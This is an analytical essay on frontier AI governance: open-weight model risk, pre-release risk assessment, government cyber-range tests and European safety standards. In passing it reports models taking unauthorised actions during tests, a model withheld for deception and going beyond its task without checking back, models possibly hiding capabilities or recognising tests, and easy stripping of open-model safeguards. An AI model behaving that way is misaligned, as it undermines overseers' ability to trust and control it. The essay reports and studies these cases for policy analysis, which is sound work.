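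In October, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, hosted the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. The signatories included the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa, the Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The statement accepted that people can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It rejected the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection from society-wide harm.

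That idea was more extreme than anything in the white paper. The signatories also acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models. The statement therefore showed that support for openness extended well beyond companies such as Meta and Mistral AI, which had a commercial interest in it. The statement did not address what to do with a model that tests had found to be dangerous.

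### The marginal-risk test

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), several of whom had signed the Mozilla statement, made the dispute more precise by proposing to measure marginal risk. This is the harm that open models make possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They checked seven studies of misuse against a six-step test and found six of the studies incomplete. For example, they criticised Seger and colleagues for giving no evidence that open models had contributed to cyberattacks. The criticism is accurate but a little unfair, since that paper was mainly about models that did not yet exist.

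One of the two examples they worked through was the use of AI to find security flaws in software. In February 2024 they judged the marginal risk to be low. Events since then make it possible to repeat the exercise for late 2026:

1. **Identify the threat.** A criminal, possibly with modest skills, uses an open-weight model to find flaws in software and break into a company.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already had programs that feed software strange inputs until it fails, and free kits for testing break-ins. They also have a natural advantage, because an attacker needs one flaw and a defender has to close all of them.
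3. **Describe existing defences.** Companies build several layers of protection, search their own code for flaws and pay outsiders who report them.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in this with an open model. By June 2026, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past the safeguards of GLM-5.2. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.
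5. **Ask how easily defenders can respond.** They can run the same models on their own code, and they know their systems better than an outsider does. But repairs take longer than discoveries. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in about a month of testing, and 99% of them were still open when *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* described the results.
6. **State the assumptions.** The 2024 judgement assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers, and would invest in using them.

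That last assumption now holds only for a few months at a time. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, partly because the model could combine several flaws into a complete attack. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, SC Magazine UK reported. By June, GLM-5.2 roughly matched Mythos at the narrower task of spotting flaws, according to SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*. In September, about five months after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos.

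So the marginal risk is no longer low, although nobody can yet quantify it. The Korean breaches show real misuse, but the attacker might have succeeded with older tools or a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues also pointed out that a closed model's developer may fail to notice such misuse, because searching for flaws is often legitimate work. The test doesn't always favour openness, since in their other example, sexual images of real people made without consent, they found considerable marginal risk even in early 2024.

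Kapoor and colleagues' test is close to the white paper's own approach to risk, which also compares a model with what people could do without it. The remaining dispute is over who has to prove what. Kapoor and colleagues asked for evidence of added harm, but the clearest evidence comes from models that are already public. The white paper would have developers wait whenever a model could be dangerous, which might delay many harmless models. Because an open release cannot be undone, some precaution seems justified when the possible harm is a pandemic, but much less so when it is more convincing scam emails.

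Comparing a new model with existing tools has another weakness, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten successive open models each raised attackers' success rate by 5% over the previous model, each increase would look small, but together they would raise it by 63%. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) retains the marginal-risk test but argues that a comparison at release cannot establish how much harm will follow, because users may later remove the safeguards. It recommends defining which changes would trigger a new evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues had already cautioned that their test does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

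### Chinese models in American companies

In 2023 the dispute was mostly about what American companies should publish. By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and American companies were building products on them. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of an investigation into this practice, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

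Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The chairs concede that such models are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. Their objections are new compared with those of 2023:

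- Developers can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products, so a company may not know that it is using a Chinese one.
- The models may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect.
- Chinese developers harvested answers from American models to build them.
- Low prices, which Chinese state support helps sustain, may give way to costly dependence. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

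The chairs compare this to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion on removing. The comparison fits the difficulty of tracing models but is weaker on dependence. A copy of Qwen on an American server will keep working whatever Beijing decides, though a company could lose access to future versions. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The complaint about copying is about how developers made the models, and has little bearing on whether publishing them is dangerous.

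The strictest of the 12 recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Others call for a list of the AI components in each product, systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an American open-weight initiative. The ban is closer to Howard's preference for regulating sensitive uses than to the white paper's proposal to delay release. It may protect a power company from a hidden fault in a Chinese model, but it would not stop the attacker in South Korea from downloading one.

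The American initiative could even add to that danger. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An equally capable American open-weight model would presumably have the same weakness. It would free companies from dependence on China, but it would not make hacking any harder unless its publisher withheld the most dangerous capabilities.

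### Whether to restrict release now

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog essay written after the Hugging Face incident, describes an open letter in favour of open-weight models. More than a hundred companies signed the letter, including Microsoft and OpenAI, which had both called for licensing in 2023. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. One argument for open weights is that users who hold them do not need a company's permission and cannot lose access when its rules change. Supporters add that criminals will get such models anyway, so everyone else should have them for defence.

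The essayist expects open-weight models to become too dangerous eventually, but would still wait for a first serious incident before restricting them. He argues that governments rarely act before a disaster, and that AI will probably make a terrorist twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should provide a warning. He acknowledges that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so a small attack might not come first. A ban after the first attack would also stop only the next release, leaving every copy of the model that caused the attack. That may be acceptable with hacking, where defenders can still repair the flaws, but it is much riskier with biological weapons.

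The supporters are right about American models that are no better than the best Chinese open-weight model, since restricting them would protect very little and harm American users considerably. But the leading closed models are still ahead, and publishing the weights of one with new dangerous abilities would give attackers those abilities months early. A limit on open release is easiest to defend for models clearly more dangerous than anything already available for download, and only while they remain so.

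### How the predictions of 2023 turned out

The white paper and Seger and colleagues were right that dangerous capabilities would come soon, at least in hacking, and that users would easily remove the safeguards from open models. It is still unclear whether open models help attackers more than defenders. Z.ai briefly limited GLM-5.3 to selected partners before the weights became public, as the white paper had recommended.

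Howard was right that the spread of models would be very hard to control and that open models would improve quickly. His account of how they would spread has held up less well, since there is little public evidence of the weight theft he expected, and the leading open-weight models come from well-funded companies rather than volunteers with gaming computers. He also argued that there was plenty of time, citing an estimate that transformative artificial general intelligence had a less than 1% chance of arriving by 2043, but little more than three years after he wrote, an open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks.

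Howard's main prediction, that licensing would concentrate power, remains untested because no country adopted the kind of licensing he opposed. Some concentration happened without it, when Anthropic alone decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview. He also feared that the EU's AI Act might in effect ban open foundation models, but the final law exempts them from some of its obligations.

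## Risk assessment before release and the rules that follow from it

Under the white paper's plan, an assessment of each model would determine whether its developer could publish the weights, sell access to the model or release it at all. AI companies and outside testers have since done many such assessments, although no licence depended on the result. The procedure can therefore be judged by how it has worked as well as by its design.

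### From planning a model to watching it in use

Anderljung and colleagues wanted risk assessment to begin before training, with the developer building small versions of the planned model, measuring what they could do and predicting the abilities of the full-sized one. They hoped researchers would discover scaling laws, or formulas, for predicting dangerous capabilities from the training data, algorithm and compute. If the forecast was worrying, the developer could change its plans, test more often during training, or wait until it had met certain safety and security conditions.

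They also suggested limiting the compute for a developer's next model to a multiple of that used for the largest model known to be safe. Suppose that model took 10^25 FLOP and the rule allowed a factor of five. The next model could then use 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or only 2.5 × 10^25 if algorithms had become twice as efficient in the meantime. Both practices were still undeveloped in 2023.

Training a frontier model can take months, and companies commonly save copies along the way to check progress. The developer would test some of these copies for dangerous capabilities, such as designing new biochemical weapons or persuading someone to commit a crime, and would test again as soon as training ended. Testing during training matters because a half-trained model can already be worth stealing, and further training may make it more dangerous.

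The developer would also assess the model's controllability. The simpler tests check whether users find its answers appropriate and whether it makes things up. Harder ones check whether it keeps refusing harmful requests when people try to trick it, and whether it can hide its abilities from testers. Researchers might also look inside the model for the causes of its behaviour. For instance, if it tracks what a user believes and this affects what it presents as true, it may be able to manipulate that user. Anderljung and colleagues expected controllability to be harder to test than dangerous capabilities.

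Under the proposal, outside experts would then examine the model. They would need experience with the most advanced models, because drawing out a new model's capabilities is partly an art. They would also need access to roughly the version customers will use, and enough time and money, since a shallow audit can create false confidence. Their results should go to the public or to a regulator. They should also be able to check later changes to the model quickly, before the developer makes them.

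After release, the developer would repeat a lighter assessment about every three months and before any large update. Between assessments, it would monitor how customers used the model, read new research on improving finished models and collect reports of incidents. If the risk had risen, it would tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Under the proposal, developers would also avoid uses in which a sudden withdrawal would itself be dangerous, which might rule out running a hospital's emergency systems on the model.

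### Counting only the risk a model adds

As with the marginal-risk test for open models, assessors would count only the harm that a model significantly adds to what people could do without it. OpenAI had already used this counterfactual test in its risk assessments for GPT-4. The quantity of interest is

added risk = (probability of harm with the model) − (probability of harm without it).

Suppose 2 in 1,000 amateurs who tried to make a certain poison would succeed using textbooks and search engines. If 3 in 1,000 would succeed with a chatbot's help, the chatbot adds one success per 1,000 attempts, even if its answers look alarming. If 40 would, it adds 38. Measuring this difference prevents a regulator from restricting a model for repeating information found in any library.

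Its weakness is that it requires estimates of how well people do with the model and without it, and testing the model provides evidence only about the first. The second is ideally estimated by giving the same task to volunteers with and without access, but volunteers can't be allowed to complete the task if it is making a biological weapon.

Anderljung and colleagues also wanted assessors to consider society's defences and how the model interacts with institutions and incentives. They argued that the final decision should also depend on the benefits of release. Including these factors makes the assessment more realistic but leaves more to the assessors' judgement.

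### The four risk levels

The assessment would place a model at one of four levels. The authors illustrated each with a system that knows some biology.

| Assessed risk | Biology example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers primary-school questions and some secondary-school ones | No extra restrictions under frontier rules, though other AI rules still apply |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature as well as a person, but has no new insights | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor closely, for perhaps 12 months |
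| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release with the best available safeguards, such as identity checks, limits on fine-tuning and bans on certain uses, and test how reliable they are |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce with enough confidence | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of a pandemic like COVID-19 and order its manufacture by itself | Do not release; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

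A developer could still experiment with a model at the most severe risk level, but only with great caution and in close consultation with independent safety experts. The developer might also need a regulator's approval.

The levels depend on more than a model's capabilities. A model with no known dangers belongs in the uncertain group unless assessors think it "incredibly unlikely" to pose severe risks, even after users find ways to improve it. For dangerous models, the quality of the safeguards determines whether the developer may release them. Two equally capable models could therefore receive opposite release decisions, and a model could move between levels without any change to its weights.

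### GPT-6.2 Astra on this scale

The scale can be tried on a real model using a British government test. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, which covers three OpenAI models. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure.

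GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had first seen a model complete an easier simulated attack only in April, when Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

The conditions favoured the model. AISI tested it with its safeguards against hacking switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore measured what the model can do, but it did not show whether a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company.

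This result rules out "no severe risk". It partly passes the counterfactual test, because GPT-5.6 Sol could not do the same job and few criminals could hire a skilled human team for $168. It does not by itself show a danger as large as the white paper called severe. But OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability "Critical" at its launch in November, and AISI thought the results supported that rating. A model qualifies if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

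The model also has many safe uses, from writing software to finding flaws before attackers do. That leaves either the level "some severe risks, but some safe uses" or the one at which the developer should not release the model. The choice depends on the safeguards that AISI had switched off. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, the earlier GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it considered higher risk.

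The share of requests that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But if each attempt were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^10). In practice, attempts are not independent, one answer is not a completed attack, and monitoring may catch somebody who keeps trying. Release with strong safeguards seems the better classification if the monitoring works. Someone who doubted the monitoring could reasonably have kept the model off the market, because the white paper never specified how much confidence is enough.

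A model's danger also depends on society's defences, which the test left out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation. If companies respond by improving their security, the same model will become less dangerous.

GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, and in November its successor did the same job in little more than a third of the time. Under the proposed timetable of reassessment every three months, a better model might have replaced GPT-6 Astra before it was reassessed. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, but published the results about two weeks after the release.

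### How good the tests are

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that methods for testing dangerous capabilities were at an early stage. They wanted tests that were standardised, objective, cheap, automatic, safe to run and protective of trade secrets, with results that strongly indicated whether a model had the capability. They also wanted a legitimate process for making any difficult trade-offs a test involved.

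Hacking tests have made much progress towards this. AISI ran three models on the same network, it was fairly clear whether a model had succeeded, and a run cost a few hundred dollars. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside company's tests on real software and hardware, which show change in the same direction as AISI's. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges labelled easy, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category. But both models did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones (39% against 30% for Astra, and 17% against 15% for Sol), so the labels are an unreliable guide to difficulty.

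Tests also quickly become too easy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer, but two models solved it in every completed run the first time the institute used it. The two models still differ in how long they take and how much they cost to run. Testing safely has also been difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 AISI test runs.

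Hacking is probably the easiest of the grave dangers to test, because testers can let a model carry out an entire attack on a simulated network. Since they can't do the same with a biological attack, they have to infer the danger from tests of separate steps. Progress in cybersecurity testing is therefore weak evidence that assessors could correctly classify the white paper's biology examples.

### When a test finds nothing

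Even a good test may miss a capability by chance. In April, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who made only three attempts had a 34% chance of seeing no successes (0.7^3). Even ten failures in a row would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of about 26%. It is therefore much easier to establish with a short test that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. AISI needed only four days for GPT-6.2 Astra because the model succeeded every time.

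Repeating a test addresses only the role of chance in the results. A tester may still not know how to elicit a model's full capabilities, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's own assessment from August, lists among its limitations that the company's models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

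The white paper addresses this through its levels. A model whose assessment is inconclusive goes into the uncertain group, where monitoring continues, and the three-monthly checks allow for techniques discovered after release. This is reasonable for a model on the developer's own servers, but it fails if the weights have been published or if the first sign of the capability is a catastrophe.

### Developers as their own assessors

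A developer that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it, and under this procedure it would carry out most of the assessment itself. Anderljung and colleagues relied on outside scrutiny to correct the resulting bias. AISI and Irregular now provide some of that scrutiny, as does the non-profit evaluation group METR, which ran a trial assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and published it as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

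In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators employee-like access, and cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six METR staff received nearly the same access as the company's own risk team in October, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

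*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR's staff have social ties to people at AI companies, which METR itself discloses, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The second point is more serious because an AI company can decline to invite an evaluator back after an unwelcome report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor for writing one. Still, METR has published unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) judged that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. Outside experts can evidently improve an assessment without power over the release.

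### Acceptable risk without a number

The white paper defines its boundaries with phrases such as "incredibly unlikely" and "sufficiently high confidence". Two assessors could agree that a model's risk is low while one means a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster and the other 1 in 100,000. If the disaster would kill a million people, those chances imply 1,000 and 10 expected deaths respectively.

Anderljung and colleagues reasonably gave no figure, since nobody could estimate such probabilities well and an invented number would have suggested false precision. They left the details to a future standard-setting process. Companies have since mostly tied their rules to capabilities instead, as OpenAI does with its "Critical" level. A capability threshold is easier to test than a probability, but it doesn't specify how good the safeguards must be once a model crosses it.

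Capability thresholds can also be vague. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A threshold needs a clearer definition, though not necessarily a probability, if a company and its reviewer can disagree about whether the same models have crossed it.

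### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. These are failures of controllability, which the white paper predicted would be the hardest part of the assessment.

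The decision probably had a commercial cost. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) described a model that should have been a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. A month earlier, OpenAI had also acted on test results during development. It could not rule out that the coming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level, so it suspended internal work on the model that lacked new security controls, SecurityWeek reported in *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra Model Raises Autonomous Cyberattack Concerns*.

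So a company can hold back a valuable product after a bad assessment even when no regulator requires it, which is evidence that voluntary assessment isn't only for show. But OpenAI chose the tests, decided what counted as passing and judged the result. Earlier the same month it had released GPT-6 Astra, which in AISI's simulations attacked systems without permission more often than two earlier models had. There may be a good reason for treating the two models differently, but without a pass mark fixed in advance, outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both. They also couldn't have stopped OpenAI if it had decided to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

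A company also still has a model after deciding not to release it. A rule that covers only release would not require the protection from theft or the limits on experiments that Anderljung and colleagues wanted for a model at the most severe risk level.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic argued in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, was low as of July. METR published its verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling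 out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

A reader can consistently accept a conclusion and reject the evidence for it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If an assessment would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high, a "low" rating reduces that chance only to about 7.6%. With a better method, one that wrongly produced a "low" rating in only 10% of high-risk cases, the chance would fall to about 1.2%. METR in effect complained that Anthropic's method resembled the weaker one. The remaining reassurance, that the models are not capable enough, will weaken with each more capable model.

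Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Examples in the internal report that were missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

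This reflects well on Anthropic's willingness to accept criticism, but it also shows a weakness in a system that depends on that willingness. Another company could have used the veto, leaving people who read only the public report with too favourable an impression of the monitoring. METR's verdict also came about three months after the date the assessment applied to, and it could not have required Anthropic to restrict a model.

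Better access has not removed the problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, which may well be true. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested that in such cases outside experts could report to a regulator instead of the public. That would have let officials examine the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

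## Who would write the safety standards

Before anyone can assess a model, somebody has to decide which tests it must take and what result is good enough. Anderljung and colleagues left those decisions to safety standards, which barely existed for frontier models in 2023. A standard is a published document that turns a general goal into requirements people can check. If a law requires a system to be "sufficiently robust", the standard specifies the tests, how to run them and the pass mark. A standard is not binding by itself, but it gains force when customers insist on it, a court treats it as the measure of reasonable care, or a law refers to it.

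### From a company's pilot to a legal duty

According to the white paper, developers would start by trying out safety practices with academics and civil society. The practices that worked would become shared best practice, then national and international standards, and perhaps eventually law. International standards are voluntary, but they still have influence because members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to use them in domestic regulation as far as possible.

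Company safety frameworks went from pilot to law in about two years, which is fast for regulation. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy stating which safeguards it would adopt if its models reached certain levels of capability, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. In 2025 the EU's code of practice called for its signatories to have one, and California's SB 53 required large developers to publish one. The pilot matters because officials who need a text quickly will usually start from an existing one.

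The EU has a settled method for the last step. In a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, the European Commission explained that since 1985 EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to private standards bodies. The Commission requests a standard, a committee of experts drafts it, and the Commission checks the text against the law. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the law. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then prove compliance another way.

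Commission officials attend the committee as non-voting observers and are not allowed to dictate its technical choices. The Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard in the Official Journal, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one already cited there. Democratic control therefore comes mostly before and after private experts write the standard.

### The candidates of 2023

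Anderljung and colleagues wanted many parties, from AI researchers to consumer representatives, to write the standards together, possibly with governments coordinating. Governments could also help by funding research, giving academics computing power, inviting public comment and requiring independent checks on the high-stakes systems they buy. They did not say who would settle disagreements, which is a serious omission if the parties disagree about how much danger to accept.

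Several bodies could have led the writing of safety standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published a voluntary guide to managing AI risk in January 2023. In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC had a joint AI committee, JTC 21, which the European Commission asked that year for standards to support the coming AI Act. The industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, was another option.

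| Candidate | Who writes the text | Force of the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Federal staff, after public consultation | Voluntary, unless a law or another agency adopts it | Its priorities change with the administration |
| CEN and CENELEC | Experts from national standards bodies, which approve the final text | Presumption of compliance once the Commission cites it | Slow, with little public access to the drafting |
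| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Voluntary | Only developers can join |
| Licensed private regulators | Competing firms and non-profits, under government goals | Compulsory for the companies they regulate | Companies may choose the least demanding one |

The last of these, a market for regulation, was the most original. Gillian Hadfield, one of the white paper's authors, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), before ChatGPT. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argued that governments have a "technical deficit" because they cannot turn laws into technical requirements fast enough, and that leaving the job to industry bodies creates a "democratic deficit" because private experts then settle questions of value that belong to the public.

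Under their plan, a government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate at which a bank's AI may approve fraudulent transactions. It licenses several private regulators, audits them against that outcome, and requires each bank to hire one. Competition should give the regulators a reason to invest in better methods, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions. Private regulators could also hold licences in several countries, sparing companies some duplication.

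This could work well for fraud, where the government can count the failures. It is much less suited to the severe risks in the white paper. Suppose a careful regulator leaves a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a careless one leaves 5%. After ten years, the careful regulator has a 90% chance of a clean record, but the careless one still has a 60% chance. A government judging by outcomes could easily renew the careless regulator's licence and discover the mistake only after a catastrophe. It would have to inspect the regulators' methods instead, which requires the technical skill it was assumed to lack. Hadfield and Clark do not claim that their model suits every circumstance.

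A company that chooses and pays its regulator has some reason to pick a lenient one, and a regulator that depends on those fees has some reason to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on government licensing and audits to prevent this. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) later proposed a softer version, in which developers could opt in to certification by a licensed private body and receive legal protection in return. The body could withdraw the protection from a company that broke its rules, but a developer that expected to fail could choose not to take part.

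### Why companies start with an advantage

In a 2023 Stanford policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warned that only a few self-interested companies knew about the risks of AI and that legislators relied on them for expertise. This is still largely true of training methods and unreleased models, but less so of testing, since the AI Security Institute and METR now design their own evaluations. Some standards also require very little secret knowledge. For example, rules about who inside a company is responsible for risk can draw on those in other dangerous industries.

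Public bodies also lack staff. According to Guha and colleagues, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs were taking government jobs. A small team can still do useful work. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found several problems, including with the level of technical detail. The Commission also rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for meeting the Act's quality-management rules, because it used a different idea of risk. But reviewing a draft takes fewer people than writing one, and officials who only review are choosing among options that others have written.

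In CEN and CENELEC, national standards bodies vote on finished standards, so it is not quite accurate to say that industry can outvote civil society. Companies can, however, more easily stay involved for the whole process. It takes years of frequent, technical meetings, and a large firm can pay an employee to attend them all. Consumer and environmental groups told the Commission's evaluators that the length and cost of the process were among their main difficulties.

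How far companies dominate JTC 21 is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated it. In reply, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence, because a headcount doesn't measure who does the drafting and an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why the complainants wanted consultants to name their clients. The Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's code of conduct forbids members to reveal one another's affiliations without consent. Outsiders therefore can't establish whether industry controls the committee.

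The European Ombudsman closed the complaint on 25 November 2026 with her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found no maladministration and judged that the Commission meaningfully reviews finished standards. She also suggested ways for it to press the standards bodies for more openness. Her inquiry was about the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle who has the most influence in the committee.

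A committee with more staff and more open meetings would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable. Guha and colleagues pointed out that applying a term like "dangerous capabilities" involves value judgements. Toxicologists can measure how much a chatbot improves an amateur's chance of making a poison, but they have no special authority to decide whether that increase outweighs the chatbot's usefulness to a million students. Even the choice of test involves such judgements, since a committee that tests a model only with beginners has in effect decided that the help it gives trained chemists matters less.

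### The remedies and their limits

One remedy is to pay for the weaker side to attend. The EU gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the European consumer body ANEC for its work on standards, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS, €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC and €1.65 million to a body for small businesses. These sums cover work on all subjects, not only AI. The funding has given these groups some influence. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, ETUC leads its task group on inclusiveness, and the small-business body chairs the group responsible for risk management. ECOS mostly just follows the AI work.

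Guha and colleagues preferred independent auditors under government oversight, modeled on the American board that supervises company accountants. This would let officials verify companies' claims without auditing every model themselves. But they warned that audits can become rubber stamps if the standards are malleable and the company hires the auditor, so auditing still requires a good standard.

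Elected politicians could address the problem of values by setting the acceptable level of risk and leaving experts to design the tests. This division is right in principle and close to what Hadfield and Clark proposed. However, politicians will often prefer a vague phrase to a number, which leaves the committee to decide how much risk is acceptable.

A government can also keep the power to write the rules itself. The AI Act lets the Commission issue its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail. This threat is credible only if the Commission has the staff to write them. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to use the power, though it might publish guidance to fill the gaps.

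### What happened to the European standards

The standards for the AI Act were due by August 2025, but in April of that year CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026. Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert, attributed the delay to the complexity of the task, the tight timetable and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most varied European committees in memory. Existing international standards also did not cover parts of the Act, so the experts could not copy from them for those parts.

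CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two organisations adopted in October 2025. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. That was a sensible response to the delay, but a smaller group leaves less room for the many parties the white paper called for. Smith reported heated disputes among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance, and saw them as a conflict between speed and consensus.

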